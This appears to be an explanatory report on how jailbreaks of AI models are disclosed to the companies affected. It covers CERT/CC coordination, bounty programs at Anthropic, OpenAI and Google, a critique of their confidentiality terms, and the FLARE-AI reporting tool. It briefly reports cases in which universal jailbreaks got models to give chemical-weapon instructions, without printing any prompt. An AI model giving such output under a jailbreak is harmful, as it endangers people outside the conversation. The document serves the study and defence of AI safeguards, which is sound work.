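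The fix has to reach many separate developers, so the team should publicize the finding widely and publish the method with the refusal rates before and after compression. If a particular product is affected, the team can withhold its name until the company has had time to respond, and anyone could still repeat the experiment.

When a researcher finds a prompt that bypasses a hosted service's safeguards, there are two reasons to tell the company privately and delay publication. The prompt would help many people who could never have found it themselves, and the company can block it for everyone. After the fix, the researcher can describe the general weakness so that other companies can check their own models, but should probably still withhold the exact prompt in case a variation works elsewhere.

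Once the developer fixes a jailbreak, no one can repeat the test, so the researcher should record the model version, the date and the model's full replies, and let vetted reviewers examine them.

The third case, a flaw in a downloadable model, is the hardest. The developer can release a corrected version but can't change the copies that people already have. Delaying publication still gives businesses that offer the model to the public time to install the new version or put a classifier in front of the old one. It doesn't stop someone who runs an old copy at home, but that person could usually remove the refusals by retraining the model anyway.

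The people who gain most from the jailbreak prompt are those who use the model through someone else's product and anyone who finds that it also works on a stronger hosted model. A sensible compromise is to warn the developer and the main distributors, then publish which versions are affected and how to protect them, and share the prompt itself only with vetted researchers.

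## How bypasses are reported to the companies affected

A researcher who wants to warn a company about a jailbreak before publishing it needs someone there to receive the report. AI companies have adopted much of the system that software makers have used for decades to handle reports of security flaws, but they mostly exclude jailbreaks from it.

### Coordinated disclosure for software

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has helped researchers and software makers deal with flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes what should ideally happen when a researcher finds a flaw.

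1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the product.
2. The company confirms the flaw, acknowledges the report and estimates when a patch will be ready.
3. The two agree to publish on the day the patch comes out, and the researcher may test the patch first.
4. Each writes a security notice and sends the draft to the other for comment.
5. The company may give the patch early to other businesses that build on its product.
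6. On the agreed day, the company releases the patch and both publish their notices, often with a standard identification number so that everyone can tell which flaw they mean.

A researcher can ask CERT/CC for help if the company doesn't reply, if the two disagree about how serious the flaw is, or if several companies' products may share it. CERT/CC can decline, for example because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy. If it accepts, it contacts the company and plans to publish 45 days later, unless it agrees on another date with the researcher. It normally publishes even if the company never replies. The researcher can still publish at any time.

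### Why jailbreaks are harder to coordinate

The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. In 2025, CERT/CC handled two that affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It notified five companies on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published on April 25 (*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, 2025). The first five had 50 days to respond, and X had 17.

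CERT/CC reports that various companies sent statements and changed their services. But its notice includes a statement from only one, DeepSeek, which described the finding as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. The notice lists the status of the other six companies as unknown. CERT/CC could deliver the report to all the companies, but its notice doesn't show which of them fixed the problem.

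Coordinated disclosure also assumes that a patch will make the details safe to publish. Fixes for jailbreaks are often only partial, so the details may never be safe to publish.

Sometimes a company can't confirm a report. Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that a language model may respond differently to the same prompt under the same conditions. If a jailbreak fails when Google's staff try it, they can't tell whether the report is wrong, they made a mistake, or the jailbreak works only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, 20 tries have an 18% chance of reproducing it (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a 95% chance requires about 300 tries.

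Jailbreaks fit the usual definition of a security vulnerability poorly, so a company whose reporting program accepts only software vulnerabilities can reject a jailbreak without assessing how dangerous it is. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope of a model's design, partly so that reporting systems would also cover problems such as bias.

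### Legal protection for testers

Looking for jailbreaks can breach a company's terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that usage policies forbid probing a model for harmful output, which is what a jailbreak test does. Longpre and Appel add in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that the terms may also prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of these clauses can deter researchers.

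A safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) contains one for researchers who follow the policy. Anthropic excludes adversarial testing of its models from the policy's scope but invites people to report jailbreaks by email, so a tester who reports one can't be sure that the promise applies. Anthropic's bug bounty terms of May 2026 are unclear on the same point.

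Anthropic also reserves the right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and Appel want companies to go further and promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a tester broke the published rules. Researchers who followed the rules would then have much less to fear from a company that disliked their findings.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Brown and Jaycox write that these exceptions allow academics, journalists and security researchers to report problems through the feedback buttons in Google's products.

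### Anthropic's open and closed programs

Anthropic treats cybersecurity jailbreaks very differently from biology jailbreaks. When it announced the return of Claude Fable 5 after a suspension, it launched a program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers are not paid, but they can tell other affected companies, and they can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

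Researchers have to apply to join the biological program, under the terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* as of May 2026. Those accepted get free access to a model for testing and a set of harmful questions that a jailbreak has to get the model to answer. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are under its internal rubric. Participants can say that they are in the program, but they can't disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

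Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that this program covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's terms mention only biological threats. A researcher whose jailbreak works only for chemical weapons may therefore not qualify.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the two programs differ because of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, since Anthropic badly needed to show that it handled cybersecurity jailbreaks well after the government's intervention. That is plausible, but there are also practical reasons for more secrecy in biology. Participants receive a list of questions that Anthropic considers dangerous, and their reports may contain the answers. A software maker can patch a vulnerability that a jailbreak reveals, but nobody can immediately protect people from a pathogen once someone publishes how to make it.

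These reasons justify keeping the questions, the answers and the working prompt secret, but not preventing a researcher from saying, long after the fix, that a universal jailbreak existed and how long the repair took. They also don't justify requiring participants to get permission before warning another company whose model has the same weakness. In its ordinary bug bounty, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organizations, but the published terms of the biological program include no such exception.

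### What other companies accept

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its biological bounty an ongoing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement. In the GPT-5.5 round, which opened in April, the agreement covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

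OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, which excluded jailbreaks when it launched in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI makes exceptions case by case for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

Google's reward program for AI flaws, announced in October 2025, also excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google asking people to report them through in-product feedback instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this in 2026. They could mark a reply as unsafe, but they had nowhere to describe the method that produced it and received no acknowledgment. They report that Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs.

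The table summarizes the latest terms found for each program, which date from October 2025 to August 2026.

| Program | Jailbreaks accepted | Who can report | Confidentiality | Top reward for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Cybersecurity | Anyone | Coordinate timing before publishing | None |
| Anthropic, biological | Universal only | Successful applicants | Permission needed, even after a fix | $35,000 |
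| OpenAI, biological | Universal only | Successful applicants | Confidentiality agreement | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Only by exception | Researchers who apply | Not stated in the announcement | Case by case |
| Google, AI reward program | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |
| Meta and SpaceXAI | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |

### The case against the current system

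In a critique published in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to missing reporting channels, broad confidentiality agreements, and companies grading reports by rubrics that outsiders can't see.

Without a proper channel, a researcher's report may go unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. This is one case, as told by Barton-Cooper. Someone at the company may have acted on the email without replying, but a researcher who hears nothing can't know whether it is safe to publish.

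But they go too far in claiming that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere to report a biological jailbreak safely. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks that obtain information about biological threats, and the company's policies give email addresses for reporting other jailbreaks. Unless Anthropic had withdrawn the form by August, outsiders could still use it then. The form is only a partial solution, because the page doesn't say when to expect a reply or when researchers may publish.

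The complaint about grading is harder to answer because a company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor, and the researcher can't check the rating against an unpublished rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies may prefer not to acknowledge reports, since a written record of a risk could later help someone sue them for negligence. They offer no evidence that this is why any particular report went unacknowledged.

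Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI and other developers before release, and so has firsthand knowledge of how companies respond. According to the critique, companies listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how serious its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI might gain if a new institution hired outside specialists to check jailbreaks, as the critique recommends. But FAR.AI also takes some risk in publicly criticizing companies it works for.

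### The companies' case

Brown and Jaycox give three reasons why Google excluded jailbreaks when it began rewarding reports of flaws in generative AI in 2023. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, which would make a complete fix infeasible.

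The point about sessions is weak for the most dangerous requests, because a user who obtains instructions for a weapon can hurt people who have never used the product. The other two points are good reasons not to pay a fixed price for every jailbreak, but Google could still read the reports and reply to them. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid much of the difficulty by paying only for universal jailbreaks that get the model to answer a set list of questions.

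Google's workload is a more practical concern. In the program's first year, it received over 140 reports about its generative AI products, and only about one in six led a product team to make a change. Jailbreaks are easier for amateurs to look for than most software flaws, so accepting every jailbreak report could make the serious reports harder to find. Brown and Jaycox acknowledge that jailbreaks have negative effects, and they planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and find ways to assess their impact.

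Google has since argued that fixing jailbreaks requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both positions can be right, since a company may be able to block one known technique quickly but still need years to make a model robust in general.

There is also a good case for some confidentiality, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept it for jailbreaks that a company hasn't fixed yet. A company that shares unreleased safeguards or dangerous test questions also needs some assurance that the recipients won't publish them. Google nevertheless has a lighter rule for the flaws it does accept. Brown and Jaycox write that "we buy bugs, not silence", though researchers must give Google reasonable notice to qualify for a reward.

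### Four immediate changes

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to make four changes now.

- **Narrower confidentiality agreements.** These would still cover harmful output and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could warn governments and other affected companies.
- **A public rubric.** An expert in biology or cybersecurity should be able to tell from it whether a jailbreak counts as severe. Ideally, researchers could appeal to an independent expert, and the company would publish how often its leaders overruled one.
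- **Reporting all year round.** Programs should cover many kinds of harm and not open for only a month or two to test one product.
- **Regular sharing between companies.** The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged an agreement for this among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies should use it and report how much they do.

The change to confidentiality agreements looks easiest to justify, because it would keep the dangerous details secret and release only information that governments and customers can use. OpenAI and Anthropic have already partly met the request for year-round reporting, since their biological programs are ongoing, but they still cover a narrow range of harms.

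Anthropic's draft severity scale shows that a company can publish a rubric for cybersecurity. But in biology, if a rubric is detailed enough for an expert to identify dangerous answers, an attacker might also use it to learn which details to look for. Having an independent expert apply a confidential rubric would avoid that risk and remove most of the conflict of interest.

### Standard reports and a clearing house

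A researcher whose jailbreak works on several models still has to contact each company separately. To address this, a March 2025 paper by 34 experts, summarized by Longpre and Appel, proposes a standard report, a disclosure program at each company with legal protection for testers, and a central body to pass reports on.

The standard report would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's output, Longpre and Appel recommend also stating how often the bad output appears. That would help with Google's difficulty confirming reports, because staff who knew that a jailbreak worked once in a hundred tries would keep trying after 20 failures.

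Under one proposal, each company's program would accept reports of safety problems as well as security flaws, and would let researchers report anonymously while staying in contact with the company. A central body, called a Disclosure Coordination Center, would send reports to everyone affected, including businesses that build on a model. It would also set a date for publication and handle requests for more time.

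Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearing house for jailbreaks, with more power over grading. It would check who is submitting, accept reports throughout the year and grade them by one standard. It would tell all affected companies and the relevant government bodies about a jailbreak at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix. Afterwards, it would pay the researcher a bounty funded by the companies and help the researcher publish. It would also publish statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long fixes take for each model.

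A clearing house for jailbreak reports would remove the need to trust each company's own grading. But one that held unfixed jailbreaks for every major model would be an obvious target for thieves, and one that relied on the companies for money might hesitate to embarrass them. It would also need their cooperation. When CERT/CC published its notice in 2025, it had no statement from six of the seven companies it listed. A new clearing house would have no more power than CERT/CC to make companies answer unless they agreed to rules in advance or a government required it.

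### FLARE-AI

Some of this system now exists in early form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source tool that turns one set of answers into a report for many recipients. They first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

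Not all of the 12 systems accept reports of jailbreaks. Google's reward program doesn't, and several others take only security vulnerabilities. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the systems are inconsistent than that researchers have many places to report jailbreaks.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted more detail, such as the exact model version and whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows reporters only the questions relevant to their case.

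The reporter first states on the form whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

Otherwise, the reporter can download the finished report or choose who should receive it. The tool suggests suitable recipients and produces the report in a format their software can read. By default, it keeps no copy on its own servers, so unfixed flaws don't accumulate in one place. But sending a jailbreak to many organizations at once gives more people access to it before anyone has a fix, and some recipients may be databases that publish what they receive. A reporter would need to check the suggested list before sending.

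*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, July 1, 2026) describes a tool for sending reports of AI flaws to the organizations affected. When the tool came out, the demonstration version delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it listed the recipients and produced a report that the user had to send. This still saves work, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in separate forms for a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

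One of FLARE-AI's connections is to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can enter the system that CERT/CC already uses for software flaws. CERT/CC staff then review them and coordinate with the affected companies where they think it worthwhile.

Nobody has yet shown that the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes, and Longpre and colleagues list measuring those effects as future work. Researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found before. These trials helped them correct confusing wording but couldn't show how companies would respond.

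### Time to fix, and changes since August 2026

There is little public evidence on how quickly companies fix jailbreaks. The best-documented case is the Fable 5 bypass, which Anthropic blocked in less than three weeks. That was probably faster than usual because of the suspension. The new classifier also raised false alarms, which Anthropic still had to reduce.

Anthropic says it will start preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It also says it is forming a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and it has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. It hasn't set a deadline for finishing a fix. Without dates for each report and fix, outsiders can't compare how quickly companies respond.

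The clearest change since the August critique is in the rewards for software flaws. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI had raised these rewards and added bonuses for good reports. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can earn up to $172,000 in total. Pogorelec mentions no change for jailbreaks. OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a universal biological jailbreak is still higher than the usual base reward for a critical software flaw, but it requires a confidentiality agreement and is open only to applicants OpenAI selects.
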